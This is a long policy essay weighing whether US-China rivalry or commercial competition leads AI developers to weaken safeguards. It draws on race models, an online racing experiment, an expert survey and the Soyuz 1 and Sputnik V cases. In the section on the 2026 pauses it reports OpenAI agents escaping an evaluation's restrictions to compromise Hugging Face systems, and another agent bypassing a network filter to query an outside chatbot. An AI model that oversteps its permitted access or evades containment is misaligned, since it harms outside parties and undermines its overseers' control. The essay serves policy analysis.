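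People who favour speed also tend not to distinguish between the claims that a country can gain a lead, that it can keep it, and that it will use it to make AI safe. Any of these could be true without the others.

The United States clearly could gain a lead. By Abiri's figures, it had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in 2025, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But these advantages in chips and money are not evidence that dropping safeguards adds much.

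Abiri thinks regulation adds little delay, and gives examples from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies try out new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorise them by 40%. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms to the regulator. These examples show regulators becoming faster, but they don't show that a company with a regulator is faster than one without, which is the comparison that matters here.

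One of Abiri's own examples also supports the other side. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months while they completed its security assessment. Abiri mentions this to show that Chinese developers are subject to rules, but it also shows that a safety rule can delay a release by months. Such delays can shorten, however. After the paperwork was standardised, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks.

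Someone who favours speed can accept that well-designed rules would slow development only slightly and still doubt that legislators will write them. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The risk of bad rules is a good reason to choose rules carefully but a much weaker reason to have none, because a filter that blocks requests for help with a bioweapon causes far less delay than requiring a licence for every new model.

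### Whether the lead would last

Abiri argues that leads disappear quickly, citing comparisons of American and Chinese models. In a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Leads shrink partly because matching an existing model gets cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model with a training run that it said cost $6 million, when American competitors were spending around $100 million. DeepSeek's total costs were probably much higher. Researchers also take their knowledge to new employers, and model weights can leak, as those of one Meta model did in 2023.

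The figures are from early 2025, and the test scores probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. By then the best models all scored so high on MMLU that the test could no longer show much difference between them.

There is also a good reply to the argument itself. A country can stay ahead by continuing to produce better models, even if rivals soon match each one. If China matched every American model six months after its release, the United States would always be six months ahead. Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have called for policies to maintain the American lead in this way. On this view, Abiri's evidence makes speed more important, because a six-month delay would wipe out a six-month lead.

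Whether a six-month lead is enough depends on what the lead is for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. To build a large lead, a state would have to stop its rival from stealing its models. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where only the top level would keep out the most capable states. A rival that was about to lose could also attack the leader's data centres.

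Those who favour speed reply that if AI systems become good enough to design their successors, a lead of a few months could quickly grow to many levels of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but point out that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case the leader would have no advantage to use.

### Whether anyone would spend it on safety

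In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but the model measures the lead before anyone takes precautions. A state that is ahead because it has more chips can give up some of its lead to be careful, but one that is ahead only because it skipped safety work will fall level with its rival as soon as it starts being careful. The model therefore supports getting ahead through investment rather than by dropping safeguards.

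People who favour speed also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety work, because researchers need the most advanced models, both to study how they fail and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that access to advanced models helps, but point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if somebody is willing to stop if it is, and a state in a close race is less free to stop.

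They add that safety research would solve only part of the problem. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could still help that owner seize power, and a rival might start a war out of fear. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and diplomacy, which fast AI progress does little to speed up.

Abiri discusses two more arguments for speed. One is that democracies should get to AGI first so that they can build good values into it before an authoritarian state builds in bad ones. Abiri replies that being first achieves little if the model leaks, because the authoritarian state can then remove its safeguards. This reply is strong where security is poor, but it supports securing the model, not necessarily slowing down.

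The other argument is that a leader's advantages grow over time while discoveries about safety spread to everyone, so a country that slowed down to do safety research would lose its position, and its rivals would get the results without slowing down. Abiri answers that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology benefited the countries that followed them, and mentions the treaty banning chemical weapons. But that treaty bound its members jointly, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a country that regulates alone.

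The same problem affects the third promise Abiri discusses, that dropping safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that it makes a country less secure by removing the checks that could stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. Someone who favours speed can correctly reply that an American rule wouldn't remove a Chinese model from the internet, and Abiri agrees that no country can deal with these risks alone. But this reply applies only to dangers that foreign models already pose. If the first model that could really help someone make such a weapon is American, its safeguards are the ones that matter, and this is most likely when the United States is ahead.

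It also matters whether the people in charge intend to use a lead to make AI safer. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown to let safety measures catch up, which is roughly what using a lead for safety would involve. Trump, by contrast, gave the American lead as a reason to keep going. A government that speeds up when its rival is close and refuses to slow down when it is ahead will never reach the point where it makes AI safe. If it means to use its lead for safety, it could say in advance how large the lead has to be and which problems it would stop to fix.

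## The view that rivalry between states is not the main cause

People who hold this view accept that the United States and China compete over AI, but doubt that this is why companies release tools with weak safeguards. They think companies would cut safeguards to beat one another even if they were all in the same country. Many also think that talk of a race between states comes largely from people who profit from it. Chinese officials and analysts add that Americans misdescribe what China is doing.

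The cause matters because a government can regulate companies that are racing one another at home, but not a rival state.

### Competition between companies

The best-known case of a company loosening its commitments is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the policy's first version, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

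Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic couldn't provide that protection at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it would withdraw the model from users, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

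The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and has two lists of measures. One is what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other is what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list alone. For its most advanced future models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, an appendix makes any promise to delay depend on competitors:

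| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead, with clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
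| It is level with or behind a competitor that hasn't contained the risk | No commitment to delay |

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors, but it doesn't mention the situation a close race would produce. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But the competitors here are companies, and the argument applies to American ones as much as to Chinese ones.

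The rewrite changed Anthropic's policy less than it appears to. A footnote in the 2025 version already said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, in which case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had promised to stop unless a competitor behaved recklessly, and now promises to stop only if its competitors are behind or careful. It also kept the filters and security measures it had introduced in May 2025, so the rewrite is evidence that its promise about future models is weaker, not that a tool already in use is weakly guarded.

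Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. It also cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible", a problem that would remain even if a company cared less about its competitors.

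The best objection to blaming commercial pressure is that it and state pressure reinforce each other, and Anthropic's own explanation supports this. The company complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said policymakers now prioritized competitiveness and economic growth. It would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety case, which would remove the advantage of being careless. If the US government refuses to create such a system because it fears losing to China, rivalry between states is keeping the commercial race going.

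The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was under way when the company rewrote its policy, is a more direct example of the two pressures working together. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic as a military customer, and a competitor's willingness to step in put Anthropic at a disadvantage if it refused. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude.

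Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies. He told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", because they spent years stalling binding rules instead of asking governments to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, fear of China helped the companies resist regulation, but they also had other reasons to resist it.

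### The pauses of August and September 2026

If commercial competition decided everything, no company would stop while its competitors carried on. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

In July, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments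 for several weeks.

OpenAI again paused work on its models in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models "with tool-use", according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

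Competitors went ahead with their own models. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, and leading Chinese companies kept launching models that month.

So a company can accept some delay even in a close commercial race. The pauses are equally hard to explain for anyone who blames rivalry between states, because OpenAI's second pause came less than two weeks after Trump rejected calls to slow down and said he wanted to stay ahead of China.

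But the August pauses are weak evidence that companies will keep the safeguards that protect outsiders. Both companies were dealing with agents that had broken, or might break, into other people's systems, and a company has selfish reasons to stop that, since customers and courts may hold it responsible. If a published model helps a stranger with an attack months later, the harm to its developer is less obvious. The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

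### The race as an argument against rules

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, is a leading critic of the idea that the United States and China are racing to AGI. He sums up his position in the title of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI is in practice mostly between American companies.

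*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, draws on their joint research. It traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to argue for government money and against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the US Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

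The most relevant example for safeguards is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Its opponents included a16z, which paid for a website to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians use the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by saying that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

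OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its comments on Trump's AI action plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it up in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Copyright has little to do with whether a model helps someone build a weapon, so in this case at least, the company was using the rivalry to get something it would have wanted anyway.

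Anthropic and Nvidia also argue that opposite policies would help the United States win the race with China, and each favors the policy that suits its business. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology.

These critics point to China's focus on spreading AI through its economy. Transformer reports that this is the aim of the government's main AI programme, AI+, which doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI but commits to none. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require. Funding is much smaller too. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding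 rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, which weakens the evidence about investment. China may be spending less because it can't get the equipment, rather than because it doesn't want to win a race. Several Chinese chief executives have said that they are pursuing AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in putting AI to use across society, but thinks that people who praise China for this underestimate its continuing interest in AGI.

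Another difficulty with calling the race a story is that many officials believe it. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior officials returned to China in every background conversation, and that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. They had little reason to pretend in private. Even if companies promote the story cynically, officials who believe it will act on it. The story may also be making the danger worse. When the United States published its 2025 action plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

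Belief in an AI race with China doesn't determine what a government does about safeguards. Biden's officials feared China and responded with export controls, but Biden also issued the 2023 order on AI safety. Trump faced the same rival and revoked that order on his first day. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so it doesn't explain the decision well. Some of Trump's advisers also think AGI is a long way off, so fear of losing a race to it can't be why they wanted fewer rules. The contrast between the two presidents is good evidence that domestic politics matters a great deal, although Chinese developers had also come closer to American ones by 2025.

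### Warnings about Chinese open-weight models

American companies are also accused of the opposite, exaggerating the dangers of AI to hobble their competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Customers can run these models on their own computers for less money, and a Mozilla report in September estimated that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

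Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow down was "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American companies at the time. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the safety concerns are sincere, but worries that governments will let the largest companies write the rules and form a "safety cartel".

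This claim comes from a source with a conflict of interest, but outsiders can check it, and the many altered copies on Hugging Face support it. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, has no American model to sell and also thinks the harm from these copies outweighs their value to security researchers. She notes that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so a copy's danger depends on what the original could do.

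The companies' warnings are harder to defend when they treat China as the source of the problem. Users can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. A rule based on what a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be removed would cover both countries' models. A ban on Chinese models would protect American sales but leave American open-weight models available.

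### China's account of the risk

Chinese state media made the same accusation in September, when Amodei called for slower AI development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the state-backed *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times* argued that excluding China would make losing control of AI more likely.

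*China Daily*, another state newspaper, also attacked Altman and Elon Musk for backing the proposal. It compared their coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes passages in which the newspaper says the Americans wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. But the newspaper also calls for the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

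Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made a more substantial criticism in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. He pointed out that Amodei says a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while proposing measures to widen America's lead over China. Amodei did write that his measures would widen it "significantly over the next 3-5 years". One reply is that a country with a bigger lead can slow down without being overtaken, but Beijing has no reason to agree to a pause that would keep it in second place.

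China's government acknowledges the risks themselves. On 14 September, the day *China Daily* published its editorial, an official standards body released an updated framework for AI safety. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that the body said AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that AI's development might exceed human control. Amodei had given the same tendency as a reason for caution. Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay on AI risk around the same time. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a team to study the risks of more capable systems.

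Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, argues on its podcast that outsiders who see only the dismissive replies miss how much AI regulation Beijing is planning. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

The Chinese position has the same weakness as the American one, because its proponents also gain from it. Schaefer says that about 70% of the altered models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones, and that publishing open weights has become a geopolitical position for China. Officials who treat American warnings as a commercial trick therefore have a commercial and political interest in doing so. A framework that warns of losing control also does not show whether a particular developer tested its model before publishing it.

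### AI as a normal technology

Another explanation for weak safeguards is that the people responsible don't expect a catastrophe. On this view, AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and society can deal with its problems as they appear. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to a column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, the United States treats the most advanced models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, as something to share and sell in order to win friends.

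The columnist used to suspect that China released its models openly only because they were behind. The decision to publish Kimi K3, a Chinese model that may come close to the American leaders, made him more confident that Beijing's commitment to openness is sincere. If he is right, a developer might publish a weakly guarded model simply because it thinks the danger is small, without pressure from a race. But he also considers a more cynical explanation, in which rivalry is part of the reason and China is betting that open models will hurt the American companies either way. If AI is only modestly dangerous, open models undercut those companies, and if someone causes a disaster with a Chinese model, the public backlash may still hurt them most.

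Dealing with problems as they appear has worked for many technologies because makers could recall a faulty product or governments could change the rules before the next accident. It also works for closed models, but much less well for open weights, which nobody can recall. The approach also relies on governments and companies to report what went wrong. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change the Chinese government's mind about open-weight releases, but based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects the government wouldn't share what had happened.

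## Do competitors take more risk when they fall behind?

The view that rivalry makes states cut safety assumes that competitors take more risk when they are losing, or when a rival has just taken a risk. Nobody can test this assumption experimentally on governments, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested it on ordinary people who raced each other online for money.

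### The rules of the race

The players were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The main analysis covers 338 of them, 44% of whom were South African. Each player acted as a company racing one competitor to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between SAFE, which moved them forward one step, and UNSAFE, which moved them forward one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know which round would be the last.

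The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, each got 50. Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose SAFE, or 2 if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player got 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

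These are the points a player could expect on average if neither player ever changed their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE against a SAFE rival | SAFE against an UNSAFE rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels, both players did much better if both stayed safe. But a player whose rival always chose SAFE could win by choosing UNSAFE just once, which put them half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, a single UNSAFE move carried a setback risk of under 7% and was worth about 103 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

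### What the players did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose UNSAFE. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose UNSAFE about 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by their choice among six coin-flip gambles before the race, did not predict how they behaved in it.

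The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than patterns the researchers predicted beforehand, and Fernández Domingos and Han label them exploratory.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose UNSAFE were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose UNSAFE half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. But some pairs may have taken more risk than others throughout. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for this, the effect is much smaller and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

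The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose UNSAFE more often than players who were ahead, though they show the rates only in a chart. In their fullest analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, each extra step behind raised the odds of an UNSAFE choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE.

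The fullest analysis also implies that after both players chose UNSAFE in a round, the one who was ahead was more likely to choose it again. Its support for the idea that players who fall behind take more risk out of desperation is therefore limited mainly to pairs that had just been careful.

One problem is that players got ahead by choosing UNSAFE, so habitual risk-takers tended to be in front. This could hide a real tendency for people to take more risk when they fall behind. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random would avoid this problem.

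### A population of imitators

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more. It has four strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, start SAFE and then copy the opponent's last move, and start UNSAFE and then copy. A player whose strategy earns B switches to one that earns A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − B))),

where β is how strongly earnings guide the choice. At β = 0, players switch half the time whatever the strategies earn.

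When β is high, "always UNSAFE" takes over at maximum risks below about 20%. "Start UNSAFE and then copy" does best between 20% and 60%, and "start SAFE and then copy" does best above 60%. "Always SAFE" never takes over, because a rival can beat it with one UNSAFE move. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts SAFE against an UNSAFE rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. The player is better off behind, because only winners can suffer a setback.

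The model roughly reproduces how often players chose UNSAFE at each level of risk. The best fit has a very low β (0.01), so earnings only weakly influence the simulated players. Because none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, the model fits the data without assuming that players fear falling behind. It is therefore better evidence that rivals copy each other's risks than that they take more risk when they fall behind.

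### From players to governments

The experiment shows that people will take risks in a race even when their own money is at stake and they are not especially fond of gambling. It can't show that competition caused them to take those risks, because every player had a rival, so there was no one developing the technology alone to compare them with.

Governments also differ from the players in ways that could matter a great deal. The players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, while governments can threaten, bargain and sign agreements. The players could see exactly how far ahead they were and how much risk they had run, but governments have to guess both. Each player decided alone within two minutes, whereas a government has advisers and testers who may object, though their superiors may overrule them.

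The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risks. An AI tool without safeguards can hurt people who had no say in its release, so a government might be less careful with it than a player was with a £2 prize. But some players may have gambled more freely because nobody else could get hurt.

### When a laggard should gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper from GovAI, gives a more precise account of why a state's position should matter. In its model, two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each can use it early or wait until it knows how to do so safely. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

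We can use the paper's rules to work out how much risk each state would accept. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough to master the technology and the laggard needs two, and breakthroughs are rare and equally likely for both. If both wait, the laggard has a 50% chance of drawing level before the leader finishes, and then a 50% chance of winning. It therefore wins a quarter of the time, so waiting is worth −0.75e to the laggard and −0.25e to the leader. If the two were level, waiting would be worth −0.5e to each.

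Suppose one state uses an early version that has a probability P of ending the race immediately, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. Using it is better than waiting if the chance of a disaster is less than P multiplied by the expected loss from waiting. With P at 0.5 and enmity at 0.6, the leader would accept up to a 7.5% chance of disaster, a state level with its rival up to 15%, and the laggard up to 22.5%.

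Falling behind makes a state more willing to take risks. But a laggard also understands the technology less well, so the same version is more dangerous in its hands. The paper therefore expects a laggard to gamble only if it is hostile and has a reasonable chance of winning. Such a laggard may become more careful once it catches up, so a close race can be safer than an unequal one. But if the laggard would rather wait, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

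The danger also depends on how much safety a state gives up for better performance. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster each time is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, both wait until they are level and then use a weaker but safer version. An improvement that cut the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous, because both states would switch to using their most powerful version at every stage. Similarly, a partly effective safeguard on a military AI tool could increase the danger by leading an army to use a tool it would otherwise have left alone.

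This perverse effect is less likely between bitter enemies. They use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer usually helps. All of these results follow from assumptions about how states weigh victory against disaster, so they describe what a calculating government with those priorities would do. The main results also hold when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, as in the experiment.

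### When safe play survives

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a related game in which developers don't react to being ahead or behind. Each developer is either always SAFE or always UNSAFE, and successful strategies spread through imitation. UNSAFE developers work s times as fast but lose everything with probability p.

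When the prize is close and large, it matters far more than anything developers earn along the way. Two SAFE developers share it at normal speed, and two UNSAFE ones share it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. SAFE is therefore better for everyone if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

But that isn't enough for SAFE to spread, because an UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize from a SAFE one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, SAFE earns more on average only if

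p > 1 − 1/(3s).

These thresholds are 33% and 78% at the experiment's speed advantage of 1.5. Between them, UNSAFE spreads even though everyone would be better off with SAFE, which is the race to the bottom that people warn about. Below 33%, the drawbacks of caution outweigh its benefits, and above 78%, developers become careful without regulation.

The experiment's three risk levels fall below, inside and above this band. Its rules aren't identical to the model's, but they lead to a similar prediction that players should mostly have become careful at 90% risk. Instead, players chose UNSAFE as often as at 60%. Either people are less sensitive to risk than the model assumes, or nine rounds gave them too little time to learn.

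Safe behavior also survives more easily when some developers have far more competitors than others, because a few well-connected developers can influence the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could change a whole industry by concentrating on this minority. That may help with regulating companies, but it is of little use in a contest between two superpowers. When the prize is very distant, developers can instead be more cautious than is good for everyone.

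### What experts expect

Many specialists take the danger from competition seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. They rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

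"Competitive dynamics" scored an average of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list of 24 risks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and about a 7% chance if they took practical, affordable precautions. Catastrophes included events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

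The survey is weak evidence about whether competitors cut safety, because its question assumed they do. The question defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, and the experts scored how bad the results would be. The definition covered competition between "AI developers or state-like actors", so the scores don't show whether the experts were more worried about companies or governments. One expert thought that companies could make the race less intense fairly easily by setting common standards and sharing safety research, but was less sure that countries could.

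Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Many of the study's co-authors also took part as experts. The co-authors include Han, who co-wrote both the experiment and the SAFE/UNSAFE game, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to AGI, so they don't all share one view of the race.

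### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union had fallen behind in human spaceflight by 1967. It hadn't launched a cosmonaut since March 1965, and the United States had flown ten Gemini crews since then. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had failed badly in all three uncrewed tests. One craft was lost on its way back to Earth, a rocket caught fire on the launch pad, and the third craft came down with a hole burned through its heat shield.

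The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 anyway on 23 April 1967, with Vladimir Komarov on board. A solar panel failed to open, and controllers cancelled the launch of a second craft that was meant to dock with Soyuz 1. When Komarov returned the next day, his main parachute failed and he died on impact. The second craft, which would have carried three people, probably had the same fault. The Soviet Union didn't fly another crew for 18 months, and American astronauts reached the Moon first.

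Falling behind may not fully explain this failure, even though it looks like the result of a trailing competitor taking a risk. The Americans had stopped flying crews after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, so the Soviet Union had time for another uncrewed flight. Soviet leaders also wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary, which would have been a reason to hurry even without a rival. The American fire also shows that a competitor can be careless while ahead. NASA had sealed the crew in a cabin full of pure oxygen, which made the fire spread very quickly.

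### Sputnik V

Russia approved its Sputnik V coronavirus vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it on only 76 people. It had not begun large trials, while American and British developers already had. Approving its vaccine first let Russia claim to have won the race, and the name recalled the Soviet satellite that had beaten the Americans into space.

The vaccine Russia had gambled on turned out to be effective. Interim results from the large trial, published in February 2021, covered about 20,000 people and put its efficacy at 91.6%. Outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data, but later studies in Hungary and Argentina also found that the vaccine worked well. Russia had also taken less risk than the announcement suggested, because it didn't begin mass vaccination until December 2020.

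Nobody could have known in August that the trial would succeed, so its good result doesn't show that the decision was sound. The haste may also have damaged trust. The World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency both held back approval over unresolved questions about data and manufacturing. By October 2021 only about a third of Russians were fully vaccinated, although distrust of the authorities and of vaccines in general also contributed.

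Soyuz 1 and Sputnik V show that a government will sometimes skip tests even when the danger falls mainly on its own people. It would have even less reason to hold back an AI tool if most of the harm would fall on foreigners. Both cases are famous because they were rushed, so they can't show how often states that fall behind stay careful.

The vaccine race also differed from the experiment because Russia's Western rivals didn't copy its shortcut. In September 2020, nine vaccine makers promised to seek approval only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They were responding mainly to fears that the White House would rush a vaccine out before the November election. But they also needed approval from regulators who could refuse it, whereas an American company can release a new AI model without asking a regulator first.

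## Have armed forces dropped safeguards to keep pace?

Most of the public evidence about armed forces comes from the United States, where the Pentagon explained in writing why it was hurrying and one of its suppliers sued it. China's military publishes much less, and Russia's publishes even less.

### What the January 2026 strategy orders

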